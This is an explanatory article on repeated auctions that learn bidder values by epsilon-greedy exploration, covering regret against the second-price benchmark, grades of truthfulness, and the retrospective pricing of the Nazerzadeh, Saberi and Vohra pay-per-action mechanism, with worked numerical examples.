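# Truthful repeated auctions with epsilon-greedy exploration: asymptotic incentive compatibility and regret against the second-price auction

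## The second-price auction, learning by trial, and what truthful means over many rounds

An auction is a set of rules that determines who gets an item and what each bidder pays when the seller does not know the bidders' valuations. Most auction theory deals with a single sale to bidders who know what the item is worth to them. Many modern markets do not fit these assumptions. A search engine sells the space beside its results repeatedly to much the same advertisers, and nobody knows in advance how often users will click on a new ad. A company that makes pictures on request sells a product whose worth the customer discovers only on seeing it. The values have to be learned while the selling goes on, and the only way to learn them is to give a bidder the item and observe the result.

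Trial allocations cost the seller money, and bidders who know that the seller is learning from them may bid or report falsely to influence what it learns. Since the late 2000s, researchers have studied how well a simple method can address both problems. In a small and shrinking share of rounds, the seller hands out the item at random. In the other rounds, it sells the item by a second-price auction based on what it has learned so far.

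### One sale

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. It is also called a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analyzed it in 1961. If bidders A, B and C value the item at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and bid those values, A wins, pays 0.6 and gains 0.2.

A cannot improve on this by lying. Any bid above 0.6 wins at the same price of 0.6, and any bid below 0.6 loses the item and the gain of 0.2. B cannot gain either, because it could win only by bidding above 0.8, and would then pay 0.8 for something worth 0.6 to it.

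*Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general proof in two cases. Let x be the bidder's value and m the highest rival bid. Bidding more than x changes the result only when m lies between x and the bid, and then the bidder wins at a price above its value. Bidding less than x changes the result only when m lies between the bid and x, and then the bidder misses a profit of x − m. This holds however the rivals choose their bids, so bidding x is always a best choice. Economists call such an auction dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or "exactly truthful" for short. It has this property because a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but doesn't affect the price it pays. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Three bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would in equilibrium each bid two thirds of their value,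 and to work that out they would need to know how their rivals' values are distributed.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the idea to many items or service levels. Each participant pays the loss its presence causes the others. With one item, this is the second-price auction. If A stayed away, B would get the item, which is worth 0.6 to B, so A pays 0.6.

If the seller repeats the sale for T rounds with n bidders (here n = 3) and knows the true expected values from the start, each round produces welfare of 0.8, the item's value to the winner, and revenue of 0.6. This is the second-price benchmark. A real seller has to learn the values, and its total shortfall from the benchmark over T rounds is its regret. Zero revenue regret means earning as much as an informed second-price auction, but a seller could in principle earn more. A seller who knew A's value could set a price just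 under 0.8, a point Nedelec and colleagues make about sellers who know their buyers' values.

### Learning by trial

We assume for now that every bidder is honest. The item's value to each bidder is now random. It is 1 with probability 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, and 0 otherwise. The seller doesn't know these probabilities and sees only what the item turned out to be worth to the bidder who got it.

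This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard form, in which an algorithm picks one option (an "arm", here a bidder) in each of T rounds, sees only that option's reward, and tries to maximise its total reward. Regret compares the average rewards of the chosen options with the average reward of the best one. It uses averages because luck alone moves realised totals by an amount of order √T, which would hide the smaller differences between good algorithms, as *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) explains.

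A greedy rule that tries each bidder once and then always picks the one with the best average can fail. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that after one bad trial, the best option may never be tried again. In the example, A's first trial fails with probability 0.2, and at least one of B and C succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, so both happen about 14% of the time. A's average then stays at zero while the average of any bidder with a success stays above zero, so the seller never picks A again and loses at least 0.2 of welfare in every later round.

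Epsilon-greedy fixes this by forcing some trials. In round t, with a small probability eta_t (the exploration rate), the seller holds an exploration round and gives the item to a bidder drawn at random. Otherwise the round is an exploitation round, and the seller gives the item to the bidder with the best current estimate. Auctions that use this rule commonly charge nothing in exploration rounds. In the example, such an exploration round yields average welfare of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.57, which is 0.23 below the benchmark. Its revenue is zero, which is 0.6 below the benchmark.

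If the seller explores at a constant rate of 10%, it loses an average of 0.023 of welfare and 0.06 of revenue per round, even after it has nothing left to learn. *Online Learning* (2018) points out that regret then grows in proportion to T. The remedy is to lower the rate over time, which Slivkins does roughly as t^(−1/3). Over a million rounds, this gives about 15,000 exploration rounds, which lose about 3,500 in welfare and 9,000 in revenue, against benchmark totals of 800,000 and 600,000.

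Exploitation rounds can also lose welfare, because the estimates are never perfect. Let Delta_t be the estimation error in round t, defined as the largest gap between any bidder's true and estimated expected value. The expected values of A and B differ by 0.2, so the seller can prefer B to A only if the two errors add up to at least 0.2. The right bidder therefore wins as long as Delta_t is below 0.1. In general, an exploitation round loses at most twice Delta_t in welfare. The price is the second-highest estimate, which differs from the true second-highest expected value by at most Delta_t.

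The usual rate of regret is easiest to derive for a cruder method, explore-then-commit, in which the seller tries every bidder N times and then uses the resulting estimates unchanged to the end. The trials add regret proportional to N. The error in the estimates shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many trials. This error can add regret in up to T later rounds, for a total of order T/√N. Increasing N raises the regret from trials and lowers the regret from errors. The two balance when N is about T^(2/3), which makes the total regret of order T^(2/3) as well, apart from a logarithmic factor. Epsilon-greedy with the falling exploration rate has the same guarantee, but it holds at every round and the seller need not know T.

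Both methods explore on a timetable, whatever the results so far. UCB, for upper confidence bound, does better by letting the results decide. For each option it adds to the average so far a margin of √(2 log T / number of trials), and it picks the option with the highest sum. An option can come out on top because it has done well or because few trials have tested it, and either is a good reason to choose it. Slivkins shows that an option trailing the best by a gap g gets at most about 8 log T / g² rounds, barring a freak run of luck. Over a million rounds B would therefore get no more than about 2,800 and C about 450, for a welfare loss below 800. In the worst case, with gaps too small to detect, UCB's regret is of order √T up to logarithms, still well under T^(2/3). (A timetable can also reach logarithmic regret, according to *Online Learning*, if the seller knows beforehand a lower bound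 on the gap and sets the rate accordingly.)

So UCB easily beats epsilon-greedy on the pure learning problem. But epsilon-greedy is attractive in an auction because its exploration rounds draw a bidder regardless of the bids, so no bidder can improve its chance of being drawn by bidding more.

### Welfare regret and revenue regret

Welfare depends only on who gets the item, because payments between bidders and seller cancel out. Revenue also depends on the price, which depends on the estimates. Welfare regret and revenue regret can therefore differ, as a few possible rounds of the example show.

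| Round | Who wins, at what price | Welfare | Revenue | Bidders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A at 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Free exploration round | random, free | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Seller estimates A at 0.80, B at 0.50 | A at 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Seller estimates A at 0.70, B at 0.75 | B at 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

In the third row, welfare regret is zero, but the seller's revenue is 0.10 below the benchmark. In the last row, the wrong bidder wins, yet the seller earns more than the benchmark, at B's expense. A bound on one kind of regret therefore does not bound the other, and a mechanism (the economist's term for a complete set of allocation and payment rules) may look good by one measure because a different party is paying.

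### Who knows what

Two different situations go under the heading of unknown values, and the results for one do not carry over to the other.

In the first, bidders know what a click is worth to them, but nobody knows the click-through rates, the probabilities that users click on each ad when the seller shows it. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies welfare in this case, and *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (Devanur and Kakade) studies revenue. In Babaioff and colleagues' version, each advertiser bids once, before the first round, and the seller then observes every click on the ads it shows. The running example fits if A values a click at 8 and has a click-through rate of 0.10, B values it at 3 with a rate of 0.20, and C values it at 6 with a rate of 0.05. The seller ranks advertisers by bid times estimated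 rate, so B beats C despite the lower bid. If the true rates were known, A would pay 6 per click, or 0.6 per showing. The per-click price is A's critical payment, the bid at which it would just stop winning.

In the second situation bidders do not know their own values. They receive the item, find out what it was worth, and then tell the seller. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) considers customers of a computing cluster, whose benefit from a given level of service varies with traffic and machine failures. *No Bidding, No Regret* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2023) considers made-to-order digital goods, such as a picture generated from a customer's request.

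A customer in the second model has much more room to lie than an advertiser in the first. The advertiser can falsify only one number, once, and the seller can count the clicks. The customer reports after every item it receives, and the seller has no way to check these reports. Kandasamy and colleagues stress that such a customer can plan over many rounds, for instance by taking losses early to gain later.

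### When a bid also buys information

The proof that truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction assumed that the auction ends with the sale. In *Value of Learning in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Li, Mahdian and McAfee show what goes wrong when the auction repeats and the seller never explores. Their model has infinitely many rounds, but two are enough to show the effect.

Advertiser A values a click at 1 and has a new ad. The ad's click-through rate is 0.8 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, and neither A nor the seller knows which. The estimated rate is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Advertiser B is established, and everybody knows that each showing of its ad is worth 0.6.

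If A bids truthfully, its score is 0.56 and it loses to B in round 1. The seller learns nothing about A, and A loses again in round 2, so it earns zero.

Suppose A bids 1.1 in round 1 instead. Its score becomes 0.616 and it wins, paying an expected price of 0.6 for an expected value of 0.56, so it loses 0.04 on average. But with probability 0.56 a user clicks, and everyone learns that the ad's click rate is 0.8. A can then bid its true value in round 2, win, and make 0.2. If no user clicks, A's estimated click rate drops to about 0.25 and B wins round 2. Overall, lying earns A an expected −0.04 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.072, compared with zero for bidding truthfully.

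Li and colleagues call the extra amount an advertiser is willing to bid its "value of learning." In their formula, the best bid is the value per click plus this extra amount, which equals the discounted worth of one more trial divided by the estimated click-through rate. Without discounting, the best bid here is 1 + 0.112/0.56 = 1.2.

Their first theorem is that the best bid is never below the value per click. The proof has to show that an extra trial doesn't hurt the advertiser on average, even though the seller also sees the result and uses it to set later prices. After the trial, the advertiser can rescale its bids to keep bid times estimated click-through rate unchanged. It then wins in the same circumstances and earns the same on average, so the extra information cannot leave it worse off and may let it do better. When the click-through rate and the rival price are both uniformly distributed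 between 0 and 1, the best bid is strictly above the value per click after any number of trials. The model treats rivals as a fixed distribution of prices, so it leaves out an advertiser's second motive for winning, which is to keep rivals from being tried.

Their remedy is to rank ads by expected value plus a bonus for uncertainty, much as UCB does. In simulations on Yahoo search data, the bonus raised revenue. A moderate bonus also raised efficiency early on, but too large a bonus lowered it. The simulations hold bids fixed and assume they equal advertisers' true values, so they don't test whether advertisers would bid truthfully under this ranking.

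All of this depends on A looking ahead. Feng, Liaw and Zhou, in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, consider advertisers who care only about the current round, and for them an auction based on UCB achieves regret of order √T. For bidders who do look ahead, the seller can cut the link between bidding and learning. If the seller learns only from exploration rounds, the inflated bid still costs A 0.04 but doesn't affect what the seller learns, so A has no reason to make it. Such mechanisms, called exploration-separated, ignore the bids when allocating any round whose outcome can affect later allocations. Because the seller must ignore everything it sees in the exploitation rounds, exact truthfulness, under the conditions worked out in 2009, comes with regret of order T^(2/3).

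### Grades of truthfulness

"Truth is a best choice" can mean several things once clicks are random, the seller tosses coins and the game lasts T rounds. From the strongest to the weakest:

1. Truth is best for every possible course of clicks and every outcome of the seller's coin tosses, whatever the others bid. Babaioff and colleagues take this as their standard. Even with full hindsight an advertiser never wishes it had lied, and it needs no opinion about click-through rates.
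2. Truth is best for every course of clicks, but only on average over the seller's coin tosses.
3. Truth is best on average over the clicks as well, whatever the true click-through rates. An advertiser may now regret its honesty after an unlucky run, and the guarantee speaks only to bidders who care about averages and are indifferent to risk.
4. Truth is best on average over the other bidders' values too, provided that those bidders are truthful and that everyone knows the distributions their values come from. This is Bayesian incentive compatibility.

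Asymptotic incentive compatibility is weaker in another way, because it allows lying to pay. It requires only that, when the others are truthful, the total gain from lying grows more slowly than some yardstick. For some authors the yardstick is the number of rounds T, for others the truthful bidder's own profit. (Kandasamy and colleagues also define a stricter version that holds however the others behave.)

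The choice of yardstick matters because a definition that uses T can count a mechanism as asymptotically truthful even when lying would multiply a bidder's profit. Suppose lying could gain a bidder T^(2/3), which is 10,000 over a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. A earns about 200,000 honestly and might not bother to lie. B wins almost nothing in exploitation rounds once the estimates are good, so its honest profit is about 3,000, from about 5,000 free items worth 0.6 each. The lie would more than quadruple B's earnings.

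Babaioff and colleagues object to approximate notions of truthfulness because a rational bidder may depart a long way from the truth for even a small gain. They add that a bidder who expects others to lie may have more reason to lie too, which would break the guarantee's assumption that rivals are truthful. They grant that approximate truthfulness is enough where bidders would lie only for a significant gain. Kandasamy and colleagues think this condition is often reasonable, especially for bidders who don't know their own values. It is less reasonable for a large advertiser with software that tunes its bids, which can look for small gains with almost no effort.

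### Grades of individual rationality

A bidder must also be willing to take part. Individual rationality means that a truthful bidder does not lose by taking part, and it also has several versions. In the strongest, ex post, the bidder never loses. In the interim version, the bidder does not lose on average, given its own value but not those of its rivals. In the ex ante version, it does not lose on average before it knows its own value. The asymptotic version guarantees only that the bidder does not lose in the long run.

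The strongest grade is easy to achieve when advertisers know their value per click, because the seller charges only for clicks and never more per click than the advertiser bid. An honest advertiser therefore cannot lose, even if every estimate is wrong. When bidders discover their values only afterwards, there is no bid to cap the price. For example, if the seller overestimates A at 0.90 and B at 0.85, A wins and pays 0.85 for an item with an expected value of 0.80.

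Such overcharges are unavoidable while the estimates are rough, so work on the second model offers only long-run guarantees. Robertson and Koyejo require that a truthful bidder's expected total gain not be negative in the limit. Kandasamy and colleagues require this only of the average per round, so a bidder's total loss may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than T. Because both guarantees concern the limit, they give little protection to a bidder who plans to leave after a hundred rounds.

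## 2007 to 2013: an epsilon-greedy auction that corrects its past prices

Search engines mostly charge advertisers by the click, which causes two problems. Advertisers have to decide what a click is worth before seeing what the clicks bring in, often for thousands of keywords at once. Clicks are also easy to fake. A website owner who takes a share of the ad revenue can click on the ads, and a rival can click to run up an advertiser's bill. In 2007 Google was testing an alternative in which the advertiser pays only when a user buys something, fills in a form or completes another action the advertiser chose in advance. Fraudsters can still fake a purchase with a stolen credit card, but that costs more than faking a click.

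Only the advertiser sees the purchase. Even a moderately sophisticated advertiser can get around monitoring software that the seller requires, so the seller has to rely on reports it can't check. Bidders also learn what an ad is worth only after it has run.

In *Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising*, Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra (2007) designed a repeated auction for this problem. They tidied the proof in a 2008 conference version with the same title. The journal version, *Dynamic Pay-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising*, appeared in 2013.

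### Leaving the price open

The seller allocates the item by epsilon-greedy, without requiring bids, and charges nothing in exploration rounds. After every round, the recipient learns the item's value and reports it, truthfully or not, and the seller updates its estimates. Setting the price is the difficult part of the design.

If the seller charged the second-highest estimate immediately, it would sometimes overcharge the winner, as in the earlier example where A pays 0.85 for an item worth 0.80 on average. To avoid this, the seller could waive the charge whenever the winner reports that the item turned out to be worthless, but that would give bidders a reason to under-report. Suppose the estimates are correct and A's price is 0.6. An honest A pays in four rounds out of five, which averages 0.48 per round, and gains 0.32 per round. If A always reports 0, it pays nothing and keeps the whole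 0.8, at least until its average report falls below B's.

Nazerzadeh and colleagues instead leave the price open and keep correcting it. Each time a bidder wins an exploitation round, the seller works out afresh what that bidder owes for all its earlier exploitation wins, and bills or refunds the difference from what it has already paid. The price of a win in an earlier round k is the lower of two figures:

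- the highest rival's expected value in round k, as the seller estimates it now
- the winner's own expected value in round k, as the seller estimated it then

The table shows how this works for three possible wins by A, with B as the strongest rival.

| A's estimate at the win | B's estimate at the win | B's estimate later | Plain second price | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
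| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

In the first row, A gets a refund of 0.25 if the seller has already billed A at 0.85. In the second row, A owes another 0.10. In the third row, A's own estimate at the time caps the price.

Neither figure depends on what A reports about the item it got in round k, so a bad report doesn't make that item cheaper. The rivals' reports determine the first figure, and the second, the cap, was fixed before A received the item. A could lower the cap by under-reporting in earlier rounds, but it wins round k only if its estimate is at least as high as every rival's. The price therefore can't fall below the lower of the seller's estimates of A's best rival at round k and now. If the rivals are honest, both estimates are close to the truth, and the proof depends on this.

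A bidder pays for its latest item only when it next wins, and if it never wins again, that item is free. This delay helps in advertising, where a user may click today and buy two days later. The advertiser can report late, or revise an earlier report, and the next price correction will include it. Robertson and Koyejo later dropped the repricing because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of rounds.

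The seller can also let bidders who know more than it does submit their own bids, and enter its own estimates for the rest. In this version, Nazerzadeh and colleagues count a bidder as truthful if its reports are accurate and its bids are, on average, at least as close to its expected value as the seller's estimates would have been.

### Mechanisms that start from a prior

Economists already had mechanisms with much stronger guarantees for bidders who learn their values over time. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the VCG idea across rounds by basing each participant's payments on its marginal contribution, which is what it adds to total welfare. Each participant then does best by telling the truth and staying in after every possible history, as long as the others are truthful. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) constructs a mechanism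 that is also budget-balanced, so the participants' payments sum to zero. Both papers were circulating as drafts by 2007.

Nazerzadeh and colleagues set these mechanisms aside because they need an exact solution to the problem of whom to try next. That solution depends on a prior, a probability distribution over the bidders' values that the seller holds before the first round. In the running example, whether the seller should try C again after a few poor results depends on how likely C is to be much better than its record, and the seller can't calculate that without a prior. Nazerzadeh and colleagues wanted a mechanism that works for any distribution. They cite the economist Robert Wilson, who criticised auction theory for relying too heavily on what everyone is assumed to know. They add that the prior-based mechanisms don't apply when the way values evolve changes over time.

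Babaioff and colleagues make a similar point about ad auctions with unknown click-through rates. VCG-style prices require an allocation that exactly maximises expected welfare, and expected welfare isn't well defined without a prior. With a prior, bidding truthfully is best only on average over that prior, so the guarantee is lost if the seller's prior is wrong.

A seller with a reliable prior can earn more than the second-price benchmark. Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2011), in *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual Pivot Mechanism*, derive the revenue-maximizing mechanism for a class of such markets. With a single buyer, the mechanism is a menu that lets the buyer pay more at the start for a lower fixed price in every later round. To write the menu, the seller has to know how the buyer's initial information is distributed.

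### What the mechanism guarantees

Let mu_it be bidder i's expected value for the item in round t, given the values it has had so far. It may change from round to round, but it must evolve independently of the other bidders' values. Write U_i(T) for the total profit that bidder i can expect over T rounds if it is truthful, and V_i(T) for the most it could expect from any other strategy, assuming in both cases that the other bidders are truthful. The mechanism is asymptotically incentive compatible if

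V_i(T) − U_i(T) = o(U_i(T)),

which means that the gain from lying, divided by the honest profit, tends to zero as T grows.

The definition compares the gain with the bidder's own honest profit. When values are between 0 and 1, that profit can't exceed T, so the definition is at least as strict as Robertson and Koyejo's, which compares the gain with T. Comparing with honest profit also addresses the earlier concern about B's small honest profit.

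The basic participation guarantee is asymptotic individual rationality. The definition of efficiency changed between versions. In 2007 Nazerzadeh and colleagues required the seller's revenue shortfall against the second-price benchmark to become negligible relative to the revenue earned. In 2008 they applied the same test to welfare and remarked that a similar condition would cover revenue.

Shen, Wang and Zuo (2018), in *Ex-post IR Dynamic Auctions with Cost-per-action Payments*, proved that when advertisers pay per action, no non-trivial auction is both exactly truthful and ex post individually rational. A seller who wants to promise that honest advertisers never lose money must therefore accept that advertisers can sometimes gain by lying.

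### Two conditions and a proof

The 2008 version puts two conditions on the learning method. Delta_t is again the estimation error in round t.

Condition C1 requires that, for every bidder i, the total error Delta_1 + … + Delta_T plus the largest value of a single item to bidder i grow more slowly than the sum of eta_t × mu_it. This last sum is n times the expected value of the free items bidder i receives. C1 sets a lower limit on exploration, because more free trials raise that sum and shrink the errors.

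Condition C2 limits exploration by requiring the welfare at stake in exploration rounds, the sum of eta_t × (highest expected value), to grow more slowly than the benchmark's total welfare.

The proof that C1 is enough begins with a lower bound on the honest bidder's profit. Each bidder gets the item free in 1/n of the exploration rounds. It can lose money in exploitation rounds, but the price never exceeds its own estimated value, so its average loss per win is at most the estimation error. Under C1, the sum of these losses is negligible compared with the value of the free items. The honest profit is therefore at least about 1/n times the sum of eta_t × mu_it. This bound is positive, so the long-run participation guarantee follows.

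The next step compares a liar with its honest self, holding fixed the rivals' values and the seller's random draws. Exploration rounds bring both the same, because the draws ignore the reports. That leaves the exploitation rounds:

- In rounds that both would win, the liar can't push the price more than about 2 Delta_t below the true second-highest value.
- In rounds that only the liar wins, the honest bidder's estimate was no higher than the best rival's. The item was therefore worth little more to it than the price, and the liar's profit is at most 4 Delta_t.
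- In rounds that only the honest bidder wins, the liar may have dodged a loss, of 2 Delta_t at most.

The liar may also walk away with one unpaid item. In the 2007 version, the gain from lying adds up to at most ten times the sum of the errors plus the value of that item. By C1 this total grows more slowly than the floor under honest profit, which proves the theorem. (In 2007 Nazerzadeh and colleagues valued the unpaid item as of round T. The bidder may have won it long before, when it was worth more, and the 2008 version uses the largest value so far instead.)

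A bidder who lies and wins more often leaves its rivals with fewer trials, so the seller knows less about them than if everyone had been honest. C1, however, measures the errors when everyone is honest. This difference is not a problem when values are independent, because the bound on the errors counts only exploration rounds, which a lying bidder can't take from its rivals.

The proof of efficiency is short. C1 makes the welfare loss from picking the wrong bidders small compared with the loss from random giveaways, and C2 makes the loss from giveaways small compared with total welfare.

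Exploration in this mechanism therefore supplies data and also gives bidders profit, which makes the gain from lying small by comparison. But a bidder receives the free items whether or not it lies, so they don't make honesty more profitable relative to lying. Paying every bidder a fixed sum each round would also make the definition of asymptotic incentive compatibility easier to meet. Judging how tempted a bidder is to lie requires the size of the gain as well as its ratio to the bidder's profit.

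### How much exploration the proof needs

Suppose first that each bidder's values are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, as in the running example. The seller estimates each bidder's expected value by its average report so far, and explores at the rate

eta_t = min(1, n × t^(−e) × (ln t)^(1+e)),

where e is a number between 0 and 1 that the seller chooses. A larger e means less exploration.

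By round t, each bidder has received at least on the order of t^(1−e) items from free trials alone, apart from the logarithm. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so Delta_t is of order t^(−(1−e)/2), and the total error over T rounds is of order T^((1+e)/2). The free items are worth on the order of T^(1−e) × (ln T)^(1+e). C1 requires this value to grow faster than the total error, so (1+e)/2 can be at most 1 − e, which means e can be at most 1/3. At e = 1/3 both powers are T^(2/3), and the value of the free items grows faster only because of the logarithm.

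In this setting the mechanism also meets a stronger guarantee. It is ex post individually rational, meaning that up to any round a bidder's total payments never exceed the total value it has reported. A bidder pays only when it wins again, and its average report is then at least as high as every rival's. The price for each past win is at most the highest rival average, so the bidder pays no more per win than its own average report. In the last row of the table of possible rounds in the previous section, B wins with an estimate of 0.75 though its true value is 0.60. Under the corrected prices, B is charged only if its average report stays ahead of A's, so it pays nothing if its average drops toward 0.60 while A's rises toward 0.80.

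Kandasamy and colleagues, who call the 2008 paper perhaps the closest to their own, note that it gives no rates for how fast the guarantees take hold, but the revenue regret can be derived. Each exploration round forgoes the second-highest value, for a total of order T^(1−e) × (ln T)^(1+e). Pricing errors add or subtract at most order T^((1+e)/2), and at most n last items go unpaid. With e = 1/3, the revenue regret against the second-price benchmark is of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. A smaller e increases the regret, and a larger one violates C1. Exactly truthful auctions for advertisers who know their value per click also have regret of order T^(2/3), so asymptotic truthfulness extends the approach to bidders who don't know their values but doesn't improve the rate here.

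The theorem as printed in 2007 and 2008 allows any e from 0 to 1/3, but efficiency requires e to be strictly positive. With e = 0, the exploration rate would be min(1, n ln t), which equals 1 from the second round on. The seller would explore forever and earn nothing, and welfare in the example would be 0.57 per round instead of 0.80. The auction would still be truthful because the items are free, but C2 would fail.

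Even at e = 1/3, the least exploration the theorem permits, the auction takes many rounds to get close to its limit. The formula gives these values for three bidders.

| Round | Exploration rate eta_t | Share of all items given away so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.99 | nearly all |
| 10 million | 0.57 | 72% |
| 100 million | 0.31 | 42% |
| 1 billion | 0.17 | 23% |

Apart from the first round, when the seller knows nothing, the exploration rate first drops below 1 at about round 977,000. Until then the seller gives every item away. Over a billion rounds, the seller loses about 139 million of the 600 million benchmark revenue. The rate doesn't fall to 1% until about round 24 trillion. The plain t^(−1/3) schedule from the previous section used about 15,000 exploration rounds in the first million. The difference comes from the factor n × (ln t)^(4/3), which is about 99 at a million rounds.

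After a billion rounds, the guarantee against lying is strong. B has received about 77 million free items, worth 46 million to it. The estimation errors add up to roughly 100,000. The proof bounds B's gain from lying by ten times that sum, or about 1 million, which is about 2% of B's profit from bidding honestly.

A seller could explore much less and still satisfy the theorem, because C1 and C2 ignore constant factors. Dividing the exploration rate by 100 would make the errors ten times larger and leave a hundredth as many free items. The bound on the gain from lying, as a share of the free items, would be a thousand times higher at any given round. It would still tend to zero, so the asymptotic guarantee would hold, but B could have good reason to lie for a very long time.

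### Values that drift

Nazerzadeh and colleagues also consider values that change over time. Each bidder's expected value starts at zero and follows a reflected Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that bounces back whenever it reaches zero. The seller uses a bidder's latest report as its estimate because an old trial is weak evidence of the current value. It also explores at a slightly higher rate, with (ln t)^(2+2e) in place of (ln t)^(1+e).

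At this rate a bidder waits on the order of t^e rounds between free trials, ignoring logarithms. A random walk moves by about the square root of the elapsed time, so the estimate is off by about t^(e/2). This error grows over time, but the values grow faster, roughly as the square root of t, so the error becomes small relative to what the item is worth. The errors add up to order T^(1+e/2) and the free items to order T^(3/2−e), and comparing the exponents gives e ≤ 1/3 again.

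The price cap now protects bidders. A winner pays at most its own estimate at the time, which is its previous report, so its total payments can't exceed its total reported value.

The analysis assumes that advertisers observe and report their exact expected value, which they can't do from a single ad. Nazerzadeh and colleagues suggest selling searches in bundles and having advertisers report their average value over each bundle.

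This example shows that the method can track changing values, but the example relies on values that grow without limit. Suppose instead that a bidder's value wandered between 0 and 1 without settling. Even a seller who explored in every round would try each bidder only once in n rounds on average, so its error would stay above some fixed level. The sum of the errors would grow in proportion to T, and the number of free items could grow no faster. C1 would therefore fail at every exploration rate, and the theorem would give no guarantee. An ad whose appeal rises and falls with the seasons seems closer to this case than to one where the value grows forever.

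### When a small gain is enough

Babaioff and colleagues were referring to this mechanism when they objected that even a small gain can justify a large lie. In the running example, suppose A's early trials go badly and its average report is 0.55, just behind B's 0.60. If A is confident in its product, it can report better results than it got, overtake B sooner, and earn about 0.2 in each round it would otherwise have lost. A keeps this incentive to lie because the seller learns from reports in exploitation rounds as well as exploration rounds, so the mechanism isn't exploration-separated. The gain is limited because free trials would soon have corrected A's bad luck anyway.

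The retrospective prices also illustrate the other half of their objection, that expecting others to lie can be a reason to lie. Suppose B's average report stays at 0.50 for a long time, then B starts exaggerating until the average reaches 0.70. This costs B nothing as long as its average stays below A's. An honest A, with an estimate of 0.80, now owes 0.70 for every past win, and its profit on each falls from 0.30 to 0.10. If A had expected this and under-reported, keeping its own average at 0.60, it would have won the same rounds, but the cap would have limited the price to 0.60 and left A a profit of 0.20 on each.

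That trick gains almost nothing when rivals report honestly, because their estimates barely move once they have settled. The proof covers only this case. If B's reports are false, the second-highest estimate can stay wrong by a fixed amount forever, and A's gain from lying can grow in proportion to T.

Babaioff and colleagues made an exception for bidders who lie only for a significant gain. That seems to describe an advertiser who would have to guess the errors in the seller's estimates and could gain at most 2%. But the exception requires every bidder to behave this way, because if even one lies for less, the theorem no longer covers the others.

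### Fake identities and skewed bids

A bidder can exploit the free items without making false reports by registering several times and collecting a share of the giveaways under each name. If B adds three false identities to its own, it holds four of the six names in the draw and gets two thirds of the free items, twice its previous share. The exploration rate rises with n, so the extra names also increase the number of giveaways. The resulting gain is much larger than a 2% gain from misreporting. The theorem doesn't rule out false identities, since it takes the list of bidders as given.

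Nazerzadeh and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that false identities are easy to create in advertising, because the traffic has to end up at a legitimate business. They suggest charging per click for advertisers without a reliable history. That would work, but it would bring back click fraud for newcomers and remove the free trials meant to reveal what their ads are worth.

Pay-per-action advertising also had its own problems. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, had called it "the Holy Grail", according to *Skewed Bidding in Pay Per Action Auctions for Online Advertising* (Agarwal, Athey and Yang, 2009). The paper studies a simpler auction, in which each advertiser names several actions and bids a price for each. The platform multiplies each bid by the estimated probability of its action and ranks advertisers by the total, but the winner pays its bids only for the actions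 it reports.

Suppose the platform estimates that each of two actions follows 10% of showings, when the true rates are 5% and 15%. An advertiser needs a total score of 0.6 per showing to win, and the minimum bid per action is 1. Bidding 3 on each action reaches that score and costs 3 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.60 on average. Bidding 5 on the first action and 1 on the second gives the same score but costs 5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.40. Agarwal and colleagues call this skewed bidding. It favours the advertisers whose action rates the platform has misjudged most, whether or not they value the space most. It doesn't always hurt the platform, because a weak bidder with a misjudged rate can drive up the price for a strong one.

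An advertiser can also create the misjudgement, because it controls its own website and can break a link or pretend that a product is out of stock. In one scheme, an advertiser reports many sales of its first product and none of its second, so the platform expects more sales of the first. In the next period, the advertiser bids a huge amount on the first product and the minimum on the second, then reports sales only of the second. By swapping the two products every period, it can stay at the top of the ranking and never pay more than the minimum. It can do this without falsifying anything by discounting the two products in alternate periods. Agarwal and colleagues show that when every advertiser looks two periods ahead and uses this scheme, the platform can end up earning only the minimum price per showing.

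They also consider requiring each advertiser to report a minimum rate for every action and a fixed total. Under that rule, the ad space goes to the advertiser who values it most, and the platform earns the second-highest value. But payments no longer depend on how many sales the ads produce, so advertisers may pay for ads that sell nothing, which charging by the action was meant to prevent.

This particular trick doesn't work against the mechanism of Nazerzadeh and colleagues. Each advertiser reports only the total value of the item, and the mechanism sets the price from the rivals' estimates, so an advertiser has no separate bids to shift from one action to another. Agarwal and colleagues likewise expect pay-per-action auctions to do better with only one action, or with limits on how fast bids and reported rates can change. By the time they wrote, Google had discontinued its programme and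 none of the major American search engines ran such auctions, though some display advertising networks did.

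## 2009: exact truthfulness raises regret to the order of T^(2/3)

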